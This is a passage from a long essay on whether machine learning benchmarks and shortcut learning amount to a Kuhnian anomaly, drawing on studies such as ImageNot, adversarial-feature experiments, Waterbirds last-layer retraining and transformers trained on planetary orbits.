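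Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher who wrote one of the published commentaries on Donoho's article, agrees that these habits made the field thrive. He has compared them to distributed optimisation, in which many processors search for the best value of a function and share what they find. Recht (2025), in *Metascience of Pull Requests*, complains that people around machine learning would rather develop more statistical tests than understand why the practice works so well. If his analogy is right, it also implies a limit, because an optimiser improves only the quantity it is given. A community that works this way will move quickly towards goals that are easy to score, such as accuracy, and may neglect those that are much harder to score, such as reliance on the right features.

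Where a score exists, it can show that remedies achieve little. In *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024), Gelman quotes the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, who had seen a graph of "certified robustness", a guarantee that no small change to an input will alter a model's answer. Each point on the graph came from a paper that had advanced the state of the art, yet together the points showed little improvement in seven or eight years. Without common datasets, each paper might have looked like a substantial step. The graph supports the claim that benchmarks reveal failure, but in this case revealing the failure had not led anyone to fix it.

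### Rankings that survive a change of dataset

Moritz Hardt, who wrote the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* with Recht, offers a more specific defence. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) starts from the critics' complaints that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and encourage models that exploit artefacts in the data. "All of this is true," he writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Statistical theory also gave researchers little reason to expect success, because they put test sets on the internet and reused them for years when, under the theory, they should have kept them locked away. Hardt asks why benchmarks nevertheless drove progress.

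Hardt answers by separating a model's accuracy from its rank. Accuracy does not carry over well from one dataset to another, even when the two are similar. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that models lost accuracy on a rebuilt ImageNet test set but kept nearly the same order. Shirali and Hardt describe a similar drop in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, using LAIONet, a recreation of ImageNet they assembled by searching captions. They trace the drop to how people selected ImageNet's pictures. Selecting by the image itself favours stereotypical examples of a class. Selecting by caption leaves more variety, because a caption reveals less about how the picture looks. Hardt concludes that rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

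*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) tests how far model rankings carry over to a new dataset, built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible at the same scale, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class. Earlier comparisons had reused ImageNet's images, classes, sources or labelling procedure, or had tested models already trained on ImageNet. Any of these could have kept the rankings stable.

Salaudeen and Hardt started from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. They used the dictionary database WordNet to list the nouns in its captions, and removed every noun that belonged to an ImageNet class. They then dropped nouns that had too few images, were too general or were associated with unsafe material, along with captions that mentioned more than one class. Finally, they used a language model never trained on ImageNet to compare the remaining captions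 with the nouns' dictionary definitions, and kept the classes that matched best. Nobody checked the labels by hand, so many are wrong. A network trained to tell whether a picture came from the new dataset or ImageNet was right 97% of the time.

They chose nine architectures that had marked the progress of image recognition. From best to worst on ImageNet, these were EfficientNet V2, ConvNeXt, Vision Transformer, ResNet, Inception V3, DenseNet, MobileNet V3, VGG and AlexNet. They trained each one from scratch on ImageNot and tested it on held-out ImageNot pictures. Since they knew which ranking to expect, they might have kept adjusting a model until it took its expected place. To prevent this, they set an equal tuning budget for all nine in advance and widened the range of settings only if a model failed to train at all.

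The nine architectures finished in exactly the same order. The sizes of the improvements matched too, once Salaudeen and Hardt divided each model's accuracy by AlexNet's on the same dataset:

| | ImageNet | ImageNot |
|---|---|---|
| Example classes | Irish terrier, Blenheim spaniel | cleats, batter |
| Labels | checked by people | assigned by software |
| AlexNet's accuracy | 57% | about 40% |
| EfficientNet V2's accuracy | 85% | about 60% |
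| Ratio of the two | 1.49 | about 1.5 |

Across all nine, a straight line relating the two sets of ratios had a slope of 1.01, with a correlation of 0.99. If the field had competed on ImageNot instead, a researcher introducing EfficientNet would have reported much the same advance. This is strong evidence that a decade of work had not merely fitted architectures to the quirks of one dataset.

The result is less secure for small differences between leading models. The nine architectures are milestones chosen from a decade of work, and most benchmark papers report much smaller gains than those separating them. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared accuracy on ImageNet's original labels with accuracy on corrected ones. The two rose together among the weaker half of the models, but less consistently among the stronger half. The choice of benchmark can also matter. *The Benchmark Lottery*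 (Dehghani, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) argues that a dominant benchmark favours methods that happen to suit it, and that when there are several benchmarks, researchers can pick the ones on which their own method looks good.

### What a stable ranking leaves open

Salaudeen and Hardt took their training and test pictures from the same dataset, so their test was i.i.d. and could not expose a shortcut. They changed the dataset between competitions, but they never tested a trained model under distribution shift.

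A ranking can therefore replicate perfectly while favouring the model that uses the shortcut. In a hypothetical dataset of cows and camels, nine in ten cows stand on grass and nine in ten camels on sand. Architecture A learns to classify by the background and gets 90% right, while architecture B learns to classify by the animal and gets 85%. If both are then trained from scratch on pictures of boats and buses, with nine in ten boats on water and nine in ten buses on roads, A uses the background again and wins by the same margin. Shuffling the backgrounds at random would reduce A's accuracy to 50% and leave B's at 85%.

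The rebuilt ImageNet test set showed that real rankings have been less fragile than this. But it was built by closely following the original procedure, so it probably kept most of the original cues. Salaudeen and Hardt also applied 17 alterations, such as random blurring and cropping, to the test pictures of both datasets. The improvements still matched across the two datasets, but even this mild shift moved ConvNeXt ahead of EfficientNet into first place on both.

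Koch and Peterson describe a field that makes small changes to whatever leads the leaderboard, and the resulting gains might be worthless elsewhere. Hardt's defence answers that worry in part, since ImageNot shows that at least the large gains were real. But ImageNot doesn't show which features any of the nine models learned to use, so the worry about shortcuts remains. Salaudeen and Hardt themselves warn against extending their result to benchmarks that people read as measures of a model's capabilities.

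### From a score to an ability

Psychologists have long had to justify the step from a test score to a trait such as intelligence. They call the trait a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. Two philosophers, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this way of thinking to machine learning. They write M(F) for the scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions and I for the conclusion somebody wants to draw:

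M(F) ∧ A → I

The scores support the conclusion only if the assumptions hold, and a more ambitious conclusion needs more assumptions. Getting from an ImageNet score to a claim about recognising objects takes three inferences. The right-hand column shows how a shortcut would affect each one.

| Inference | Assumptions it needs | Effect of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation: the model would score the same on more data of this kind | The test data are independent of the model, i.i.d. and numerous enough | None, because the cue works on the new data too |
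| Extrapolation: it would score the same on other benchmarks for the task | Results hold up across related datasets, problems and metrics | The score falls wherever the cue is missing |
| Conceptualisation: it would do as well at the task itself | The benchmark captures the task, the data represent each class and the metric reflects success | Too few of the examples that would expose the cue are in the data |

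Freiesleben and Zezulka find the first inference well supported for ImageNet. The second fails for accuracy but holds fairly well for rankings. The third is plausible only within limits, partly because the ImageNet competition counted an answer as correct if any of a model's five guesses matched the right label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would count as a correct answer. They conclude that ImageNet rankings could track engineering progress, but that absolute scores need much more caution.

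A claim about an ability such as legal reasoning also requires a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to others, and test questions that represent the behaviour the theory links to it. Tests of people often fall short because they leave out part of the ability they are meant to measure, or because something irrelevant to that ability affects the scores. A shortcut is an example of the second problem, and Freiesleben and Zezulka note that such influences are hard to detect because they can raise a score as well as lower it.

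Low scores are no easier to interpret. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 submitted models tried to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model reached 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for being laid off. Such outcomes may be unpredictable, but the dataset had only 4,242 families for 12,942 features, and later interviews found influences that the survey had missed. In *The Unpredictability Conundrum*, Recht (2025) admits that he has no good account of what would be compelling evidence that prediction is impossible. One can always object that the data were poor or that the target lacked construct validity. Likewise, if every method fails a robustness benchmark, researchers still don't know whether the methods or the test is at fault.

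### What defenders can reply

Defenders can use this analysis to support their view. If a claim about an ability assumes that results hold across related datasets, a robustness benchmark tests that assumption. Researchers who build one after discovering a shortcut are examining the weakest part of their own argument, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend. This defence seems right, provided that the researchers then narrow the claim to fit the evidence. Passing a test with cows on beaches supports the claim that a model can recognise cows on beaches, and perhaps against other unfamiliar backgrounds, but not yet under all conditions.

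A benchmark can also score whether a method finds the right structure in the data, rather than how well it predicts. Donoho describes a challenge in which Stephen Ruberg and colleagues generated artificial clinical-trial data from models they kept hidden. More than 100 competitors tried to identify the subgroups of patients built into the data, for a first prize of $30,000. The organisers could score the answers because they knew the true subgroups. The same approach would work for shortcuts wherever researchers can make the data themselves, as Geirhos and colleagues did with their stars and moons. It is much harder with photographs from the web, where nobody has a complete list of the cues. Some contests also hide information that competitors need to judge whether a feature ought to matter. A commenter on Gelman's post who had entered several contests on the platform Kaggle complained of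 variables labelled only "Var1" to "Var400".

Rankings are enough for a developer who only needs to know which of two models is better. But someone deciding whether to use either model needs to know how often it will be wrong, and accuracy on a benchmark does not carry over to new data. In practice, people also cite the scores themselves. Hardt observes that technology executives recite to shareholders their models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions.

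Hardt does not expect the stability of the ImageNet years to last without further work. Language models train on huge amounts of web text, so one model may beat another because its training data included more material resembling the test. To even out their preparation, he proposes training every model on the same task-specific data just before evaluation. Benchmarks that combine many tasks can also be unstable, because adding a weak model to the comparison can change the ranking of the strongest ones.

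Openness has become a problem for benchmarks. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recommends treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone puts its data online or sends it to a model. It proposes replacing fixed public benchmarks with procedures that organisers can repeat, and giving up some reproducibility if necessary. That would sacrifice part of what Donoho credits for the field's progress. Recht points out that even researchers who can download and retrain a language model often don't know what text it learned from, which limits what they can conclude from its results.

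## The view that there was no anomaly to absorb

Critics and defenders of benchmarks agree that shortcuts showed something had gone wrong. Another view is that shortcuts did not contradict anything researchers had good reason to expect, so there was no anomaly in Kuhn's sense and nothing for benchmarks to absorb. One can defend this view by arguing that learning theory never guaranteed success under distribution shift, that shortcuts are real patterns that count as errors only because of human purposes, or that machine learning is not the kind of science Kuhn described.

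### What learning theory guarantees

Suppose a model f gets a fraction R̂ of n test examples wrong, and R is its true error rate on the distribution P that the examples came from. If the examples are independent and played no part in choosing the model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the two. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|R̂ − R| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.014, so in at least 95% of such tests the measured error lies within 1.4 percentage points of the true one. The inequality does not mention any other distribution. For a new distribution Q, the most we can say in general is that

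R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + TV(P, Q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. If no training photograph shows a beach and every new one does, this distance is 1, and the bound allows the model to be wrong every time.

A program that fails to recognize cows on beaches therefore contradicts no theorem. Newton's theory gave a figure for the motion of the moon's perigee that observation contradicted, but learning theory gives no error rate for cows on beaches. Nguyen adds in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that theorists have no generally reliable way to say which inputs count as out-of-distribution.

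This view is right about the theorems, but researchers expected more than the theorems guaranteed. Few people need a program that sorts pictures into ImageNet's categories. According to Nguyen, the benchmark mattered because researchers took a high score as evidence that a model could cope with varied scenes and tasks. That inference works only if the model has learned the intended concepts, and some high-scoring models had learned shortcuts instead. Nguyen doesn't count how often researchers made the inference, so the essay is better evidence that the expectation existed than that everyone shared it. Zoubin Ghahramani presumably didn't share it, since he called the i.i.d. assumption a lie.

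The field based its expectations on measured performance more than on theory. Classical statistics suggested that very large models would generalise worse than simpler ones, and that training them would get stuck in poor solutions. Deep learning succeeded anyway, and researchers kept enlarging their networks while theorists tried to explain why it worked. Nguyen concludes that measured performance has replaced theoretical understanding in AI. If researchers trusted the scores despite the theory, they can hardly excuse misleading scores by saying that there was never a theoretical guarantee. Shortcuts therefore do not require a change to the mathematics of empirical risk minimisation, but researchers do need to revise how they infer an ability from a score.

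### Learning from labels that look wrong

The best experimental support for treating shortcuts as genuine patterns comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. Many researchers regarded them as aberrations, and some later built leaderboards for resisting them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the label (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, 2019).

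They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that does not meet the second condition is non-robust. Empirical risk minimisation selects for usefulness alone, so it does not favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well. The texture is a shortcut because a model that relies on it does well on an i.i.d. test but fails under a shift that leaves the cat recognisable to humans.

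To find out whether non-robust features are enough to learn from, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else was helpful:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training image they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sent every class to another one. Under such a rule, all dogs might become cats.
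3. They altered the image imperceptibly until the classifier assigned it to the target class.
4. They relabelled the image with the target class, so that a picture of a dog now carried the label "cat".
5. They trained a new model on these images and labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They did the same with a version of ImageNet that has fewer and broader classes.

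| Training set | Accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test | Accuracy on the restricted ImageNet test |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target classes set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The score in the bottom row is lower than the one in the middle row but arguably more surprising, because when the target classes follow a rule, the visible content of the training images consistently points to the wrong answer. A model that learned only to call visible dogs "cat" would do worse than guessing on the ordinary test. The new model must have picked up something in the alterations that also occurs in unaltered photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon", because people decide which changes to an image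 ought not to matter.

### Challenges to the experiment

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example works this way, and they discuss two early challenges in their footnotes. Gabriel Goh found that a little of the accuracy in the random version could come from robust features that had leaked into the alterations. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained the same way, and a new model could learn almost nothing from them.

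Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. With ordinary adversarial examples, they got 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for targets set by a rule. With examples built to fool a single network, they got only 11.3% and 7.8%. After a random flip, crop, rotation or change of colour, the attacked network returned to the correct label for about 86% of these examples, whereas 95% of the ordinary ones kept their false label. The paper calls the fragile examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular network that do not reflect any pattern in the data. Bugs make up a smaller share of successful attacks as the attacks get stronger. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 3 steps on a scale of 255, about 40% of successful attacks had little effect on other networks. At 8 steps, almost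 none did.

Others doubt that the patterns should be called features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on datasets that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They used ordinary supervised training and three methods that learn from images without labels, for instance by filling in hidden patches. Then they fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, networks given robust features kept 79% of the accuracy they would have had with normal images, while those given non-robust features kept 31%. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of learning. Their result narrows Ilyas and colleagues' claim but doesn't refute it, because a pattern can predict labels on new photographs and still be of little use for reconstructing a picture.

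A third challenge is that the vulnerability may come from how networks store features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. An attacker can nudge many overlapping features at once until the wrong one becomes active. In small networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more overlap went with greater vulnerability, and training on attacked inputs reduced the overlap. In a full-sized image classifier, they could test only the effect of such training, using an indirect measure of overlap. They suggest that a new model can learn from the relabelled images because the alterations contain mixtures of useful features.

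Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the two explanations using artificial data with 30 strong and 70 weak features. A small network trained on attacked inputs dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. But Elimadi had made the strong features 30 times larger than the weak ones, so the result is weak evidence about photographs. Elimadi regards the origin of adversarial examples as unsettled, as do Gorton and Lewis. Even so, the central finding has held up: networks can learn from patterns that people cannot see, and some of those patterns generalise to new photographs.

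### Errors relative to a purpose

Whether it is a mistake to rely on a shortcut that predicts the label depends on the purpose of the task. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call background, texture and secondary objects "non-essential features", but they are non-essential only because of that purpose. Some researchers try to determine which features are essential by asking which ones cause the label, but most simply decide that a bird classifier should use features of the bird.

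Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, gives a general reason why no one could settle this from the data. Machine learning is a form of induction, and induction always needs assumptions that the observations do not supply. People bring these in when they formulate the problem, collect the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. On this account, a network that recognises cows by grass has made no error of reasoning, because it has found a regularity in the examples. The people who chose the examples had assumed that the animal was the only regularity worth finding.

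But a claim about an ability can be false even when the cue behind the performance is real. Hans could not add, but people believed he could because von Osten's head movements reliably indicated the right answer.

Human purposes also matter less in some cases than in others. If an invisible alteration changes a model's answer, the model is wrong by a human standard of similarity, and such alterations are rare unless somebody makes them. But a model that fails to recognise a cow on a beach is wrong by the standard of its own training labels, which apply to cows in any location. People still have to decide that the task includes beaches, but once they have, the model's answer is incorrect regardless of how anyone thinks cows should be recognised.

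### What the network had learned about birds

A network's use of a shortcut might still show less about its abilities than it seems to. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto photographs of places. In the standard training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst.

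Kirichenko and colleagues varied the proportion of birds on matching backgrounds. They tested each network on the usual pictures and on pictures of the same kind of birds against a plain grey background.

| Training birds on a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, usual backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

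The networks in the lower rows relied heavily on the background, yet they could tell the birds apart almost as well as the network in the top row once the background was gone. They had learned the intended features and given them too little weight. (All of them started from a network already trained on ImageNet, which may have helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other data without this head start.)

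The remedy follows from how such a network is built. Its earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers z₁ to z_d, and the last layer adds them up with weights:

score = w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d + b

Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer, using a small set of pictures in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that repeating this procedure raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 72.9% to 92.6%, and average accuracy from 91.2% to 93.5%.

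Changing the weights in a network's last layer cannot always recover the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. They could still recover the vehicle from the network's features with high accuracy when the digit agreed with the label in 99% of the training images, but not when it agreed in all of them. Le and colleagues found a subtler problem in photographs of skin, where coloured patches appeared beside many benign growths and no malignant ones. New last-layer weights raised accuracy on malignant growths without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign growths without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Heatmaps suggested that some of the network's units responded to the growth when it was alone and to the patch when there was one, although Le and colleagues caution that the heatmaps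 may be inaccurate. If the two features do share a unit, no choice of weights in the last layer can separate them.

These results favour the view that nothing fundamental went wrong. If ordinary training supplies the right features, a shortcut looks like a calibration problem that researchers can correct in minutes with existing methods. But to make the correction, someone must know that the background is the shortcut and collect pictures in which it doesn't predict the object. The correction would not have helped the researchers who used PASCAL VOC for years without noticing the source tag.

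### Equal scores, different models

Sometimes the training data and the i.i.d. test don't determine which rule a model will learn. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the i.i.d. test but behave differently under a distribution shift. The only difference in how the models were trained may be their random starting weights. Ye and colleagues say small datasets are a common cause, because several hypotheses can fit them equally well and the learner tends to settle on the simplest.

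Le and colleagues' results contain a mild example. They trained the same network on Waterbirds five times with different random seeds. Accuracy on landbirds over land, the most common kind of picture, had a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points across the runs, compared with 1.74 points for waterbirds over land. Part of the difference arises because accuracy on landbirds over land was close to 100% and had little room to vary. The adversarial bugs are a more extreme case. Crawford and colleagues altered pictures so that one network gave the false answer they had chosen 98% of the time, while networks that differed only in their starting weights were largely unaffected. They had to search for these pictures, so we can't infer from the experiment how often such networks would disagree about natural ones.

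Someone who thinks there was no anomaly can cite underspecification as support. It explains failures under shift without contradicting learning theory, since all the models in question meet the theory's guarantee. Scientists are also used to evidence that fits more than one hypothesis.

On balance, though, underspecification counts against the view. Those who defend shortcuts as genuine patterns say that a model uses whatever predicts the label best. This cannot explain which rule the model uses when several predict the label equally well. The choice then depends on the model's inductive bias or on chance. Underspecification also makes the problem with scores worse. If two models have the same score but only one has the intended ability, we cannot tell from the score which one has it.

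### Is there a paradigm?

Kuhn defined anomalies relative to a paradigm, so a field without a paradigm cannot have anomalies in his sense. *Paradigmatic Revolutions in Computer Vision*, a six-page NeurIPS workshop paper from 2022, applies Kuhn's stages to the field. It describes researchers as eager to accept the deep learning models that now lead computer vision, but argues that these methods "cannot fully constitute a paradigm for computer vision in the Kuhnian sense".

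Others use Kuhn's term "paradigm" more readily. Cristianini, in *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence*, treats the move to data-driven methods as a paradigm shift, in which one set of assumptions and values replaced another. Cristianini observes that a community often conveys such assumptions implicitly, through the success stories it chooses as examples of good work. Nguyen also calls deep learning a paradigm, though one that prioritizes performance over explanation.

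The disagreement is partly about how much a paradigm must contain. If a paradigm needs a theory that explains why the methods work, deep learning does not have one. If shared examples of success are enough, AlexNet's victory on ImageNet is an obvious candidate. It led researchers to expect that a better score meant better vision, and shortcuts conflict with that expectation. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a field lacks a paradigm or is losing one. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn wrote that research in a crisis closely resembles research before a first paradigm, except that the disagreements are smaller and better defined.

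One could also set Kuhn aside by arguing that machine learning is engineering. The better support for this in Kuhn is his exemption of "exclusively instrumental" puzzles from his rule that every puzzle is also a counterinstance. If researchers only want a cow detector that works, its failure on beaches is a defect to repair rather than a counterinstance. Kuhn's remark a few lines earlier that some finished theories become "tools for engineering" gives the argument little support, because his example was geometric optics and machine learning has plenty of unresolved problems.

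That would be a good defence if researchers had claimed only that their programs worked on certain photographs, but they also claimed that the programs recognised objects. Engineers would have their own reasons to worry, since they consider a test seriously flawed if it passes a product that is likely to fail in service. As Nguyen points out, a benchmark stands in for all the conditions that developers cannot test, so it has to predict how a system will perform in use. Developers of neural networks mostly lack the well-understood theory that aircraft designers can rely on for conditions they cannot test.

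### The argument without Kuhn

The main charge of the absorption view is that researchers kept inferring abilities from benchmark scores after shortcuts had shown the inference to be unreliable. The charge can be made without the words "paradigm", "anomaly" or "crisis", and it does not depend on whether machine learning is a science.

Without Kuhn's historical cases, the argument gives no reason to think the field ought to have had a crisis, so the absence of one needs no explanation. Critics would have to show the harm directly, by finding people who trusted a model because of its score on a robustness benchmark and then saw it fail when conditions changed again. Defenders could answer with methods whose gains carried over to shifts they had not been tested on.

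## The view that the failures call for a different kind of learning

Some researchers think that shortcuts should have led the field to look for another way of learning, but they disagree about what is missing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that neural networks do not learn rules, while advocates of causal methods think that networks learn correlations when they need to learn causes. Two studies from 2025 give both sides some support. But Kuhn held that scientists give up a paradigm only for another one, so a crisis would also have needed a workable rival to ordinary training.

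### Marcus on rules and outliers

Marcus's argument predates deep learning. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he says that in 1998 he gave several examples of what people now call distribution shift. In the best known, he trained small networks on the identity function, which returns whatever number goes in. He wrote the numbers in binary and used only even ones for training, so the last digit was always 0. The networks handled new even numbers but returned an even number when given an odd one. A person who has seen 1010 go to 1010 and 0110 go to 0110 expects 0111 to go to 0111.

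The networks failed because of how they learn. Training changes the weight on a connection in proportion to the signal it carries. The last input digit never sent a signal, so the weights leading from it never changed, and the output unit for that digit learned only to stay at 0. Nothing the network learned about copying the other digits carried over to the last one. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus blames this "localism" for the trouble that networks still have with outliers, cases outside the space of their training examples. He told the interviewer that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function".

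Marcus's networks, like a network that recognises cows by grass, learned a rule that fits their training data. The rule "copy every digit but the last, then write 0" fits the even numbers as well as the identity function does. Marcus wants machines to share the inductive bias that makes people prefer the identity function. He proposes adding symbol manipulation, which he describes in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* as treating thinking like a kind of algebra. The rule f(x) = x contains a variable, so it applies to odd numbers even if the training data included none. Researchers use the term "neurosymbolic" for systems that combine such rules with neural networks.

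In his 2018 essay *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus wanted researchers to treat deep learning as one tool among many, and he has never asked the field to give up neural networks. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that AI needs more than scaling and call neurosymbolic methods the most promising path, though they admit that the label covers many different designs. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, from April 2026, Marcus describes existing hybrids as "lights into the future, not full answers", but leaves little doubt that he would rather spend the next trillion dollars on them than on language models. In an interview summarised by NYU (2026), Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural networks, also urged companies to change course and move to architectures that better understand the physical world.

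Marcus has a weaker record on particular failures than on the general problem. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, pointed out that later models soon fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed in OpenAI's GPT models. Marcus accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. This is the absorption argument applied to lists of errors instead of benchmarks. The position is coherent, but hard to test if no number of corrected errors can count against it. Language models have since produced machine-checked proofs of famous open problems, which is hard to reconcile with a strict inability to go beyond their examples. Marcus could answer that a proof checker is a symbolic program and that a model working with one is a hybrid. He might then be right about the remedy,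 but the field would have adopted it by adding tools to its existing models, without a crisis.

### Causes in place of correlations

Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues made the case for causal methods in *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (2021). They start from the fact that one can break up the joint distribution of several variables in many ways. One of these follows the causes:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) · … · P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

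A variable's parents are its direct causes, so each factor describes one mechanism. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanisms are independent, meaning that changing one does not change the others. They therefore expect most distribution shifts to alter only a few factors. For example, when a photographer moves from a meadow to a beach, the mechanism that supplies the background changes, but the one that gives a cow its outline does not. A model with a separate part for each mechanism could keep most of what it had learned, whereas a model that has learned a single mapping from pixels to labels has no separate parts to keep.

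A photograph supplies pixels rather than variables such as "cow" or "grass", so the learner has to discover the variables as well as the relations between them. This is why the approach is called causal *representation* learning. The learner also needs assumptions, or data from experiments, because several causal structures can usually produce the same observations. This approach explains shortcuts more precisely than Marcus's account does, because it implies which shifts a model should handle. In 2021, though, it was mostly a research programme and did not yet have methods that worked on ordinary photographs.

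### Orbits without a law of force

Nobody can write down the right mechanism for recognising cows, so it is hard to tell whether a network has learned it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a problem with an agreed mechanism, the motion of planets under Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict a planet's next position from simulated orbits. The model had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million sequences. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that from guessing that the planet would stay where it was.

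Newton's law also gives the force on a planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. Vafa and colleagues trained the model a little further to output this force. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and the model predicted the rest poorly. They then repeated this with thousands of simulated systems and ran symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, on the predicted strength of the force. It returned a different formula for each of five samples. In one formula, the force was the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses and did not depend on distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times.

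Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. When they trained it further on small artificial tasks about the board, it tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. Predicting moves had not required it to tell them apart. But the original training did help it judge which player had more tiles, raising its accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%.

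Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only test for a mechanism specified in advance. Their evidence about general-purpose language models is also thin. They gave three models from 2025 the orbits in five solar systems, with ten true force values for each, and asked the models to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor, but the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces.

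Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, raise a more serious doubt by tracing the failure to details of the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates directly, adding noise so that the network would learn to recover from small errors. They also varied how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998). With only two, they could read off the force (R² of about 0.999).

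So a transformer can represent Newton's force after ordinary training. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew Newton's equation needs exactly two. As with the stars and moons, the right inductive bias came from people who already knew the answer. The network given 100 positions made more accurate long-range predictions, so a researcher choosing by score would have rejected the Newtonian one. We also don't know whether the Newtonian network would do better on a new task. A quantity can be readable from a network's activity without the network using it, which is one reason Vafa and colleagues preferred to test how a model learns.

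### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks with practically identical outputs. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. A small network drew each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour, and one line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of reducing the loss in many small steps, to train a second network to draw the same skull. Because the only input is a position, they could display what every unit computes as a picture.

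The bred network is orderly. Left-right symmetry appears in its early layers, and different units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. Changing one weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches with no symmetry until the final layer, and changing any weight just distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation", fractured because separate mechanisms do the same job on the left and the right, and entangled because jobs that should be independent interfere with one another. They compare it to software full of copied and pasted code.

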